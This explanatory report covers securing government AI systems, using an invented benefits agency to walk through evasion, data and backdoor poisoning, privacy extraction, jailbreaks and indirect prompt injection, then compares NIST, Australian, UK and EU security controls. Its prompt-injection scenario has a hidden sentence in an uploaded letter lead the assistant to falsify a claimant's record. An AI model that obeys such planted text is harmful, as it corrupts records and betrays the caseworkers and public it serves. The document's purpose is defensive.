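# Securing government AI systems against adversarial attack: security controls, authentication and authorisation

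## How government AI systems are attacked, and why a login does not settle it

Government agencies use machine-learning models to sort applications, check faces and answer staff questions, and some now let the models act through other software. These models learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, which gives attackers a way in that ordinary software lacks. An attacker may change what a model does without breaking into the agency's network, by choosing what it learns from or reads.

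Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the reference taxonomy of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency whose security guidance most federal departments follow. The March 2025 edition, which is still current, defines the attacks as those that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine-learning systems. It leaves conventional intrusions against the surrounding computers to older classifications.

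Agencies already assess their computer systems for security. But in *SAFE-AI*, a framework from the non-profit MITRE Corporation, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) warn that assessors who built their criteria on conventional systems may miss threats specific to AI, partly because AI systems often do not behave the same way twice. They add that training a large language model costs so much that most organisations will acquire one from outside, with little or no way to find out what risks it carries.

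### A benefits agency as the example

This example uses an invented benefits agency. Members of the public apply on its website by filling in a form and uploading payslips, tenancy agreements and letters. A classifier gives each application a fraud score, and applications above a threshold go to an investigator. The rest go to caseworkers, who use an assistant built on a large language model. The assistant summarises the application, looks up the benefit rules and can update the claimant's record, for instance by marking a document as verified.

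An attacker has seven parts to consider:

- the public input, meaning the forms and attachments that applicants send
- the training data, which is several years of past applications, each with an investigator's verdict of fraudulent or genuine; the agency retrains the classifier every few months as new cases close
- the models themselves, each a file of numbers that training has set (the agency trained the classifier and bought the language model)
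- the serving interface, the software that passes inputs to a model and hands back its outputs
- the document store, which holds rules, guidance and case files; the assistant fetches passages from it and adds them to its input before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation
- the tools, which are functions through which the assistant reads and changes records
- the staff accounts of caseworkers, investigators and engineers

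Kressel and colleagues divide an AI-enabled system more coarsely, into environment (networks, computing, storage), platform (the application, the AI software and the operating system), model and data. They require every risk to be addressed in at least one of the four. By "data" they mean material for training and tuning. A payslip that someone uploads is used for neither, and appears in their scheme only as input to the model. They therefore give little detail about the part of the agency that is open to everyone.

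### Predictive, generative and agentic systems

A predictive system assigns an input to a category or gives it a number. Most predictive models, including the fraud classifier, learn only a decision boundary, which is a dividing line between classes. A generative system produces new content, such as text or images, that resembles its training data. An agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions with limited supervision. In the loop Vassilev and colleagues describe, software prompts the model, reads the output to choose a function and its inputs, runs the function, and puts the result into the next prompt.

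The agency's assistant was a generative system while it only wrote summaries, and it became an agent when somebody connected it to the records database. The model may not have changed, but a bad output can now alter a claimant's file without going through a caseworker.

The taxonomy is also directly relevant to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025), a project to write security requirements for AI systems. NIST divides these requirements by system type in much the same way, with separate sets for assistants, predictive models, single agents and groups of agents.

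### What each attack needs and what it gains

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. As in computer security generally, the attacker may aim to make a system unavailable, make it produce wrong results (an integrity violation), or obtain private information. For generative systems they add misuse, in which the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on the model.

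An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, where they know everything about the model, to black-box, where they can at most send inputs and see the results. Researchers use the strong white-box assumption mainly to test how a system would fare in the worst case. For an agency, the attacker's capabilities matter most, because those are what access rules can take away.

#### Evasion

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. The attacker must control the input, as any applicant to the benefits agency does. In the research literature the alteration is often tiny. A change to a photograph that no person would notice can make the model put it in a class the attacker chose. A benefits form is harder to alter in one respect, because it must still make sense. Its dates have to agree, for example, and the salary has to fit the job. If the attack succeeds, a false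 claim gets a low score and no investigator sees it.

An attacker who can query the model repeatedly can search for an alteration that works. If the serving interface returns the score, the attacker can estimate which changes lower it; if it returns only "refer" or "do not refer", the search takes longer but still succeeds. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The attacker can also train a substitute model, find alterations that fool it, and send those to the real one. Researchers used a substitute model to help them get past Proofpoint's commercial email filter.

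Attackers outside the laboratory have mostly used cruder methods, so an agency that prepares only for sophisticated attacks may still be fooled. In the second half of 2020, the face-recognition service ID.me, which several US state workforce agencies used to verify people claiming unemployment benefits, detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures and videos of other people. The figure excludes any attempts that ID.me missed. Federal prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had verified fake driving licences through the same service while wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Vassilev and colleagues also report a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had cropped, masked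 or blurred images without using mathematical optimisation.

#### Poisoning

Poisoning means corrupting training data or a model so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. In data poisoning, the attacker must control some of the training examples, and sometimes their labels too. Poisoning can make the model useless or cause errors only in a few chosen cases. In backdoor poisoning, the model behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern, then gives the answer the attacker planted. The attacker usually has to put the pattern into both the training data and a later live input.

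Applicants to the benefits agency supply the training examples, while investigators supply the verdicts that label them. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack "clean-label" when the attacker cannot choose the labels. This limit gives the agency only partial protection, because a fraudulent application that nobody catches enters the training data with the verdict "genuine". A fraud ring whose claims are missed therefore also trains the next version of the classifier to pass similar claims. An insider who can edit verdicts could corrupt the classifier more easily, for example by making it lenient towards everyone who names a certain employer.

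To poison a model, an attacker needs control of the model file or of the supplier that produced it. The exposed part of the agency's system is its bought-in language model. Researchers have shown that backdoors in a pre-trained model can survive both later training on the buyer's data and additional safety training.

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases they document are old. In 2016 users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In another case, somebody fed near-identical ransomware samples to the VirusTotal malware service until it misclassified that ransomware family. All three systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them. The agency's classifier also learns this way, but more slowly.

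#### Privacy attacks and model extraction

Most attacks on privacy require only the ability to query the model. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This can be harmful even if nothing else leaks, because being in a study of patients with a rare disease reveals a diagnosis, and being in a file of fraud investigations would be nearly as damaging. Data reconstruction recovers the content of records, and property inference recovers facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of people with a sensitive attribute.

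Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. An exact copy is impossible, and making one that behaves identically generally takes a prohibitive amount of computation. But an attacker seldom needs either, because extraction is often a step towards another goal. A fraud ring with a rough copy of the classifier, for example, could test its applications without the agency logging the attempts.

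The assistant also leaks information in simpler ways. A language model can repeat material from its training data, and it can repeat anything in its current input, sometimes just because a user asks. Vassilev and colleagues note that a model may reproduce word for word the database rows or PDF passages that its designer meant it to summarise. If the assistant has wider access than a caseworker does, he could use it to read a file that the records system would have refused to open for him. For models that keep learning, Kressel and colleagues say that once a model has changed after exposure to sensitive information, the agency must treat the model itself as sensitive.

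#### Misuse

In a misuse attack, the attacker is the user and needs only to be able to type. The usual method is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer or owner has tried to prevent. For example, someone on the agency's staff might get the assistant to write convincing fake letters to claimants that use the right terminology. An attacker who controls the model file can also retrain the model until it stops refusing requests.

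#### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives instructions and data through one channel. When a caseworker asks for a summary of an application, the assistant's software combines the agency's standing instructions, the caseworker's request and the text of the application into a single input. Nothing in that input reliably separates instructions from data. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs commands that someone typed into a form field.

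In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the assistant. Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, who must control something the model will read, such as a web page, an email, a document in the store or, at the benefits agency, an attachment. The user is often the victim. The injected text can sit in a part of the document that people do not see, and it can aim at any of the goals above. It might disable a function the assistant needs, or make the assistant leave an inconsistency out of a summary or send case data to an outside address. Where the assistant can act, the injected text can trigger an action.

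### Two meanings of authorisation

Agencies have well-developed ordinary defences against these attacks, and most begin with authentication, which establishes which person, service or agent is making a request. A caseworker who logs in with a password and a security key has authenticated herself. Authorisation then determines whether the authenticated party may do what it requests. This caseworker, for example, may open only cases from her own district. NIST describes authorisation as a right or permission to access a system resource.

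US government practice also uses "authorisation" in a different sense. NIST's glossary defines *authorization to operate* as a decision by a senior federal official to let an information system run and "to explicitly accept the risk" to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation. The official bases the decision on an agreed set of security controls, which are stated safeguards that an assessor can check.

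Software makes authorisation decisions thousands of times a day, each about one request. An authorisation to operate covers the whole system, and a named person answers for it. An agency could run a strict login on a system that no official ever approved, and an approved system can still give a file to the wrong caseworker. When someone in a federal agency says the assistant "is authorised", they could mean either kind of authorisation. The difference matters because an official's signature does not restrict what the assistant may do with any particular record, nor does it guarantee that anybody looked for the attacks above. If the assessors missed them, as Kressel and colleagues fear, the official has accepted a risk that nobody described to her.

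### Who asks, and what the request contains

A claimant applying to a government agency logs in under her own name and uploads a letter from her employer. The website checks her identity and that claimants may upload letters. The letter contains a sentence addressed to the agency's AI assistant. The next morning a caseworker logs in, opens her case, which is in his district, and asks the assistant for a summary. The assistant's account can read attachments and update records. The model treats the sentence in the letter as an instruction and marks her income as verified.

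Every access check in that chain was correct, but the record is now false. The claimant never used the assistant, so no rule about who may use it could have stopped her. Evasion is a simpler case of the same problem. A permitted person sends a permitted form, and the attack is in the form's contents. Access control checks the sender and the action, but not whether the content of a valid request will mislead a statistical model.

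A private company might respond by choosing its users more carefully, but a benefits agency must accept and read applications from anyone entitled to apply. Agencies do inspect the content they receive, but inspection is less certain than a password check. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, and they point out that the models used to screen prompts for attacks can themselves be attacked. Since the known remedies for prompt injection do not offer full protection, they suggest that designers assume it can happen wherever a model processes untrusted input, and limit the harm it can cause.

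Authentication is still very useful in the parts of the agency that are closed to the public. It keeps outsiders away from investigators' verdicts, the model files and the internal serving interface, which makes several attacks much harder to start. It also ties queries to accounts, so the agency can notice a user who sends 900 slightly different applications and cut that user off. The table covers authentication alone, with every account verified and nothing else changed.

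| Attack class | Access the attacker needs | Would authentication alone stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An input of the attacker's own; repeated queries help | No, applicants are permitted users |
| Data poisoning | Some training examples, sometimes their labels | It keeps strangers from editing stored data and verdicts; it does not stop poisoned applications |
| Model poisoning | The model file, or the supplier that made it | It protects the agency's copy from strangers; it does not help if the model arrived corrupted |
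| Privacy attacks and model extraction | Queries | Only against people without an account |
| Misuse and direct prompt injection | Queries, as an ordinary user | Only against people without an account |
| Indirect prompt injection | A document or page that the model will read | No, the attacker need not log in to the assistant |

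## What governments require, and how an attack becomes a control

Engineers need to know what to build and assessors need to know what to look for, so governments turn lists of attacks into security controls. For example, copying a model takes many queries, so one Australian control requires a limit on how often users can query it. Australia has written a series of new controls like this one, while the United States is still trying to adapt its existing controls.

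### From a threat to an official's signature

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Using the cyber security framework* (2026) sets out the process in six steps. The directorate is Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, and the text is part of its Information Security Manual, which it revises every quarter. It drew the steps from NIST's risk management framework, so the American process is much the same. At the benefits agency they would run like this:

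1. Define the system. The agency decides where the system ends, how much its work depends on it and what harm a compromise would do. It has to settle here whether the bought language model and the document store fall inside the boundary.
2. Select controls. Staff choose controls from the manual, adjust them and record them in a security plan. The authorising officer approves the choice.
3. Implement the controls, and record where the result differs from the plan.
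4. Assess them. An assessor finds out whether each control is in place and works as intended, then reports on weaknesses and recommends repairs.
5. Authorise the system. The officer reads the security plan, the assessor's report, the list of outstanding repairs and the plans for incidents, changes and monitoring, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. Monitor the system, and go back to the officer if the risk changes.

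If nobody considers an attack when selecting controls, the later steps will miss it too, because the assessor tests the controls in the plan and the officer mostly relies on the assessor. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that its controls are not an exhaustive list for any type of system, and expects each organisation to analyse its own risks as well. An agency will struggle to analyse the risk of an attack it has never heard of, such as clean-label poisoning.

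The officer can also authorise a system conditionally, with an expiry date or with some functions switched off while engineers make repairs. At the benefits agency, she might let the assistant write summaries but withhold its access to the records database. This would be more useful than full approval, because an injected instruction could not then make the assistant access the records.

Authorisation also does not last through every change. The agency may have to do further work after events such as a new threat, a serious incident, a major change of architecture or the discovery that a control works less well than planned. Connecting the assistant to the database would surely count as a major change. Retraining the fraud classifier is a less clear case, because it leaves the architecture alone but replaces the part of the system that makes the judgements. The agency would have to decide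 in its monitoring plan whether each new version needs another assessment.

### NIST's draft overlay for predictive models

The American counterpart of the Australian list is SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Each control has a code, such as AC-06 for the sixth control in the access-control family. A number in brackets, as in SA-11(02), marks an enhancement, which is an optional strengthening of a basic control. Federal agencies rate each system as low, moderate or high impact according to the harm a compromise could do, and start from the baseline of controls for that level. An overlay then adjusts the baseline for one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, this can involve selecting controls from the catalogue, modifying them, adding guidance or filling in values that the catalogue leaves blank.

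NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI ahead of a workshop on 14 January 2026. The outline is a discussion draft with several sections still to be written, but it shows how NIST derives a control from an attack.

To build the overlay, NIST starts from the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which gives every attack an identifier (evasion, for example, is NISTAML.022). NIST matches these identifiers to controls in SP 800-53, notes which of those controls are already in the moderate-impact baseline, and tailors the selection to a use case. It assumes that the organisation has rated its AI system as moderate-impact and put the whole baseline in place, so the overlay needs to cover only the risks that predictive AI adds.

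This assumption keeps the overlay short, but an agency that had rated its classifier as low impact would start with fewer controls. It could follow the overlay faithfully and still lack controls that the overlay assumes are in place. NIST makes a similar assumption about enhancements, which may appear in the overlay without the basic control they strengthen. It asked reviewers to suggest other ways of deciding what to assume, and says it will revisit the question.

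#### The résumé-screening case

NIST proposes two use cases. The first is predictive maintenance, where a model reads sensor data and orders repairs before a machine fails. The second is recruitment, which closely resembles the benefits agency. A model scans candidates' résumés, predicts who will succeed and does the first round of screening. The employer later updates the model with the results of interviews and hires, so inputs written by strangers help shape its next version. In both cases the model may run on the organisation's own computers or on a supplier's.

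Suppose the benefits agency applied the draft to evasion. One control that NIST links to NISTAML.022 is SA-15(01), under which developers set quality metrics. NIST's guidance for the overlay suggests that these metrics can include benchmarks for resilience against known attack types, and that organisations should not deploy a model that misses its targets. The agency might write 1,000 altered versions of known fraudulent applications and require the classifier to refer at least 950 of them to an investigator. The assessor would then check that the agency had set the target, run the test and recorded the result, and the authorising official would decide whether to accept that result.

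The weak point is that NIST lets the organisation choose the number, so the agency could require 500 instead of 950 and still have the control in place. Such a control makes the agency measure something and answer for the result, but it does not guarantee a robust classifier.

#### What the moderate baseline leaves out

The outline works through 11 example controls, of which six lie outside the moderate baseline. In the table, the attack names replace NIST's identifiers.

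| Example control | In the moderate baseline? | Attacks NIST links to it |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Yes | Model poisoning, data poisoning |
| CM-02, baseline configuration | Yes | Targeted poisoning, model poisoning |
| CM-04, impact analyses | Yes | Evasion |
| RA-05, vulnerability monitoring and scanning | Yes | Targeted poisoning, model poisoning |
| SI-04(02), automated real-time monitoring | Yes | Model extraction |
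| SA-11(02), threat modelling and vulnerability analyses by developers | No | Data poisoning, evasion, supply-chain attacks |
| SA-15(01), quality metrics | No | Evasion |
| SA-15(08), reuse of threat and vulnerability information | No | Evasion |
| SC-05(03), detection of denial-of-service attacks | No | Model extraction |
| SC-07(10), prevention of exfiltration | No | Model extraction and other privacy attacks |
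| SI-03(08), detection of unauthorised commands | No | Model poisoning |

The five controls in the baseline are routine for any IT department: limiting access, recording configurations, reviewing changes, scanning for known flaws and watching for odd activity. Three of the other six concern what developers do before a model goes live. An agency can therefore fully meet the moderate baseline with a classifier that nobody has threat-modelled or tested against a known attack. This supports Kressel and colleagues' worry about conventional criteria, at least for the examples NIST chose.

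NIST adds to the "discussion", the explanatory text that accompanies a control, for all 11 controls, but none of the examples rewords the requirement itself. It proposes a value for only one control, RA-05, where it suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation sets. For least privilege, NIST explains in the new text that the rule covers training pipelines and AI agents as well as people, and recommends a separate identity for each. An assessor who reads only the requirement may therefore accept a list of staff accounts without checking for those identities.

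The mapping is also unfinished. NIST's guidance on real-time monitoring mentions poisoning and evasion, but the only identifier listed with it is for model extraction. NIST describes the examples as illustrative and lists 48 more controls and enhancements that it may include, from penetration testing and output filtering to automatic voltage controls. At least one of these, SI-10(05), would be awkward for a benefits agency because it restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The agency can require a format, but it has to accept applications from people it has no reason to trust.

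#### Volumes, dates and a new name

NIST plans to publish the work as a series of reports:

- NISTIR 8605, the overview and method
- NISTIR 8605A, using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- NISTIR 8605B, adapting and using generative AI
- NISTIR 8605C, controls for AI developers
- NISTIR 8605D, single agents and groups of agents

NIST intended to release drafts of the overview and the predictive volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 June. The other drafts were to follow through 2026 and 2027, with the whole series final in 2027 if resources allowed. As updated on 20 October 2026, NIST's project page had no public drafts, only the concept paper of August 2025 and the January outline.

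The order of release disadvantages agencies that already use agents. The benefits agency's classifier falls under the volume NIST has developed furthest, but its assistant is an agent, so it falls partly under the volume planned for last. Until that volume is released, the agency's security staff must work out for themselves how the general controls apply to the assistant.

On the same day in October, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), or COSIS. An executive order of 29 September had told federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST has not changed documents issued earlier, so the January outline keeps the old name. The new abbreviation is likely to cause confusion because SI was already the SP 800-53 prefix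 for System and Information Integrity. SI-04, for example, is a monitoring control for any computer system and has nothing to do with super intelligence.

### Australia's numbered controls

Australia puts its AI controls in the same manual as its rules on passwords and backups, not in a separate overlay. Each control has a number, a revision count and the date of its last change. The September 2026 edition of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) contains 19 controls for AI applications. All 19 apply at every classification level, from non-classified systems to TOP SECRET. Only two date from September 2025 or earlier.

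The AI controls began with two entries in the Australian Signals Directorate's *June 2024 Changes* (2024). ISM-1923 recommended that developers mitigate the Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, a list of common risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). ISM-1924 recommended that applications evaluate the "sentence perplexity" of users' prompts, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a language model. Some jailbreaks add a string of near-gibberish to a request, and a perplexity check can catch these strings because they are very improbable. The check is unlikely to catch an attack written in ordinary sentences.

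Neither control remains in its original form. The Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2025 changes* (2025) records that ISM-1924 now covers all generative applications, and unintended behaviour as well as harmful content. The notice does not mention dropping perplexity, but the current text, which carries the date of that revision, only requires applications to evaluate prompts "to detect and mitigate adversarial inputs or suffixes" and does not specify a method. Agencies therefore no longer have to install a filter that attackers can avoid by writing plainly. The control is also harder to assess, since almost any filter could count as evaluating prompts. The same revision added ISM-2072, which requires developers to store models in a file format that cannot run code.

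The OWASP control lasted until the end of that year. The Australian Signals Directorate's *December 2025 changes* (2025) rescinded ISM-1923 and added 11 controls, ISM-2084 to ISM-2094. In place of one instruction to deal with somebody else's list, agencies got separate requirements:

- documentation of each model's characteristics, uses and security risks (ISM-2084)
- no exposure of exact confidence scores (ISM-2085)
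- checks on the source and integrity of models and training data, and on the data's accuracy (ISM-2086 to ISM-2088)
- monitoring of performance, limits on the rate of queries and limits on computing resources (ISM-2089 to ISM-2091)
- fine-grained permissions, and access to sensitive data according to a person's role (ISM-2092 and ISM-2093)
- filtering of outputs for sensitive data and improper content (ISM-2094)

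The manual takes headings such as "Excessive agency" and "Unbounded consumption" from OWASP's 2025 list, and the directorate still recommends that list as further reading. But an assessor can check a limit on queries more easily than decide whether a developer has "mitigated" ten broad risks.

The 2026 editions went beyond the model itself. The Australian Signals Directorate's *March 2026 changes* (2026) made an organisation's board or executive committee accountable for keeping AI secure, controllable and under human supervision. It also added ISM-2103, which forbids training models on an organisation's data without the data owner's explicit prior consent. In June the directorate added a control on deleting a chat session's prompts and outputs when the session is removed from an application. The trade publication IDM, in *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, interprets the June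 edition as a shift towards treating AI as a participant in software development and a tool that defenders should use, as well as a system to protect. The current edition does recommend using suitable AI models to supplement older methods of security testing.

The AI changes in the Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2026 changes* (2026) mainly concern agents. Each agent must now have its own identity and an entry in a register (ISM-2133 to ISM-2135). Further controls limit an agent's tools and permissions, require it to treat retrieved content as untrusted, and require logs of what it does (ISM-2156 to ISM-2159). The directorate also tightened ISM-2113, which previously required applications to flag actions the organisation had defined as risky so that a person could approve them. Applications must now obtain human approval before any sensitive or high-impact action. If the benefits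 agency had never listed "mark income as verified" as a risky action, the old wording would have let the assistant go ahead. Under the new wording, an assessor could argue that the action needs approval even if it isn't listed.

None of the 19 controls requires anyone to test a predictive classifier against altered inputs. Hiding exact scores and limiting queries slow down an attacker searching for a weakness, and ISM-1924 covers only generative applications. The manual calls for general vulnerability assessments and penetration tests, now at least every six months instead of once a year. A penetration tester could include evasion, but the control does not mention it. NIST's draft is more useful here because it includes resilience benchmarks.

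#### Who must follow the manual, and who checks

The Australian Signals Directorate describes the manual as advice, which no organisation is legally required to follow unless legislation or a lawful direction compels it. The duty on Commonwealth bodies to follow it comes from the Protective Security Policy Framework. According to a law firm's summary, Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* (2025), the framework is mandatory for non-corporate Commonwealth entities, meaning departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. Government-owned companies and corporate entities should treat it as better practice, and state agencies have to apply it when they handle Commonwealth classified material. iTnews' *ASD draws a hard line on developers lacking security skills* reports that all Australian government agencies and organisations that process government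 data must follow the manual, which may be slightly too broad.

For systems up to SECRET, an organisation may use its own assessors or hire one from the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP), and its chief information security officer, or a delegate, accepts the risk. The same agency can therefore build, assess and authorise a system. The directorate's assessors and Director-General assess and authorise only TOP SECRET systems. Cybernion, a security firm that follows the manual's revisions, told clients after the June edition that IRAP assessors would test AI features against the new controls on any system holding data marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above. But assessors will differ in how well they know AI, and the directorate says only that they should have an appropriate level of experience with the type of system they assess.

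### British, European and other American rules

The United Kingdom relies on a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in January 2025. Its 13 principles run from the design of a model to its disposal. The European standards body ETSI based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on the code in April 2025, and then a European standard, EN 304 223. No regulator inspects organisations for compliance with either. However, an agency that buys a model can bind the supplier to the ETSI requirements by writing them into the contract.

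Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security. It calls for measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It does not list prompt injection, but the duty is broad enough to include it. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name, so an agency that trains its own eligibility model may be the provider and bear this duty.

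That duty does not apply yet. It was due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers will assess their own systems for most high-risk uses, and national market-surveillance authorities can investigate afterwards.

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget set AI policy for civilian federal agencies in its binding memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The memorandum requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" uses. These are uses in which the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. The requirements concern whether a system works and treats people properly, and do not necessarily include testing it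 against someone who is trying to fool it.

Congress was more specific about defence. In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, it directed the defence department to adopt a policy for securing its AI against threats that include prompt injection, model extraction and model tampering. It also ordered a framework of security requirements for contractors that supply AI. Neither applies to a civilian benefits agency, even if it buys from the same suppliers.

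### Whether AI needs a framework of its own

Critics of the American and Australian approach can argue that these catalogues were written for conventional software, where a flaw is a mistake that somebody can find and patch. A classifier that misjudges a cleverly altered form contains no such mistake. On this view, assessors who find AI covered in a few extra lines of a long list will rely on familiar checks. A separate framework, with its own tests and specialist assessors, would force agencies to address the difference.

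NIST replies, in its description of the use cases, that the security of AI systems "is closely intertwined with" the security of the infrastructure they run on. Many organisations already use SP 800-53 and have procedures for planning and assessing controls. NIST argues that those controls give a common technical foundation, and that organisations can manage risks to AI with methods similar to those they use for any software.

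The benefits agency example partly supports this reply. The sentence hidden in a claimant's letter causes harm through the assistant's account, that account's permissions and a records database, all of which the agency must secure anyway. Two frameworks could lead to two assessments, neither of which covers the dangerous connection between the model and the database. A separate framework also would not provide a reliable defence against prompt injection, which is what is most clearly missing.

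But AI may need new controls even when it is kept within existing cyber security. Australia kept its process and still had to write new controls, in several editions within a year. NIST has so far kept its controls and added explanations, though it has invited proposals for controls that SP 800-53 lacks. The Australian method looks better on this evidence, because assessors check requirements, while optional explanations are easy to skip. Even Australia may partly separate AI from the rest of cyber security. AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber-emergency response team, relayed a press report that the directorate will retire the Essential Eight, its short list of priority defences, within two years. The broader series that would replace it might treat agentic AI as its own domain.

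The table sets out whom each instrument binds and who checks compliance.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What is voluntary | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 and the draft AI overlay (US) | Federal agencies, for the SP 800-53 baselines | The overlay, a draft that organisations apply as needed | The agency's assessors and authorising official |
| Information Security Manual (Australia) | Non-corporate Commonwealth entities, through government policy; others if law, a direction or a contract requires it | Everything, for organisations under no such duty | The agency's own or IRAP assessors; the directorate for TOP SECRET systems |
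| Code of Practice and ETSI standard (UK and Europe) | Nobody, unless a contract adopts them | All of it | The buyer, if the contract provides for it |
| AI Act, Article 15 (EU) | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Nothing within its scope, though the choice of measures is flexible | Mostly the provider, then market-surveillance authorities |
| Memorandum M-25-21 (US) | Civilian federal agencies | Its minimum practices, for uses that are not high-impact | The agency's chief AI officer and the budget office |
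| Defence authorisation act for 2026 (US) | The defence department, and AI contractors once their contracts include the requirements | Nothing for the department | The defence department and Congress |

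## Controlling who can reach a model and the data behind it

Many of the controls in these catalogues concern access. At the benefits agency, a caseworker's question passes through a login service, an interface, a document store and a model before she gets an answer. The software can check something different at each point, and a check at one rarely makes up for a missing check at another.

### One query from login to log entry

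Suppose a caseworker in the northern district asks the assistant whether a claimant's declared earnings match her payslips.

1. Login. The caseworker enters a password and touches a security key, and the login service checks both. Without the key, anyone who has tricked her out of her password can ask whatever she can ask. In guidance that it wrote with agencies from ten other countries, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends phishing-resistant methods such as FIDO2 keys, which do not work on a fake login page. It wants them for AI systems and also for the repositories that hold training data.
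2. Token. The login service issues a token, a short signed record of who she is, her role and district, which service the token is for and when it expires. Later software checks the token instead of asking for her password again. If nothing checks the expiry time, a stolen token works indefinitely. A token also keeps her old permissions after she changes jobs, so one Australian control (ISM-2049) requires software to make people log in again when their permissions change.
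3. Interface. The serving interface verifies the token and decides whether a caseworker may use this model for this purpose. Without that check, anybody who gets onto the agency's network can query the model directly, and researchers still find model servers on the open internet that accept queries from anyone.
4. Retrieval. The search software returns only documents that this caseworker may open. If it does not check, passages from other people's cases go into the model's input.
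5. Inference. The model turns text into more text and cannot verify who is asking. The software around it has to make sure that the input contains only what belongs there. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, warn that a long conversation can carry earlier passages forward with no fresh check, so the software should test them again at every turn.
6. Output. A filter looks for material such as bank details or other claimants' names before the answer appears on screen. Without it, a mistake made during retrieval goes straight to the caseworker.
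7. Log entry. The agency records who asked, what she asked, which documents the search returned and what the assistant answered. If the log names only the assistant's own account, an investigator cannot tell afterwards which of several hundred people saw a file. The log now contains claimants' data too, and needs protection of its own.

Four controls from the Australian Signals Directorate require authentication and authorisation of clients whenever a network interface lets them change data or reach data that is not public. ISM-1817 and ISM-1818 cover interfaces accessible over the internet. ISM-2013 and ISM-2014, which date from March 2025, apply the same rule inside an agency's own network, where it would probably keep its model server. Two further controls, ISM-1910 and ISM-2015, require central logs of calls to these interfaces.

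A "client" in these controls is the software that makes the call. The assistant's web page could arguably satisfy the wording by authenticating itself to the model server with its own key, without passing on the caseworker's identity. The document store would then receive every query from the same caller and could not apply her permissions.

### Roles, attributes and assignments

Role-based access control assigns permissions to jobs. An agency might define the role of caseworker, list what a caseworker may do and give the role to 600 people. Auditors can check the list easily, but the control is coarse because all 600 people can open the same files. Attribute-based access control applies a rule to properties of the person, the document and the circumstances. The agency might allow access if the person is a caseworker, the document's district matches hers and she is using an agency laptop.

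Restricting benefits staff to files from their own district still lets them open files they are not working on, which they should not do. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter rule on an invented clinic with 24 users and 105 documents. Its software gate releases a patient's record only if the user has a suitable role and is assigned to that patient. Of the 2,520 possible pairings of user and document, the policy allowed 259. In another 367, the user had a suitable role but no assignment, so checking roles alone would have allowed more than twice as many pairings as it should.

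They also tie each role to the setting that grants it, so a doctor acting as an administrator does not get a doctor's access. The benefits agency would need a similar rule for a caseworker who claims housing benefit herself, since she may read her own file as a claimant but should not be able to edit it as staff.

Australia's controls on role-based access and fine-grained permissions (ISM-2093 and ISM-2092) do not define how fine the permissions must be. An assessor could accept a rule based on districts or insist on one based on assignments. Finer rules take more work to maintain and depend on accurate records. If a case moves to the southern district and nobody updates its label, the access control will apply the wrong rule without raising an error.

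### Accounts that belong to no one

Much of the traffic around a model comes from programs using non-human identities, which are accounts, keys or certificates that belong to a service rather than a person. NIST recommends a separate identity for each program. It also suggests, in its draft guidance on least privilege (AC-06), that organisations restrict each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

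At the benefits agency, the training pipeline needs to read closed cases and verdicts and write a new model file, but it does not need to change verdicts. The public-facing inference service needs to read the approved model file and should not be able to replace it. If both run under one shared account, a flaw in the inference service gives an attacker write access to the next version of the classifier. With separate accounts, the same flaw lets the attacker read the model file but not alter it.

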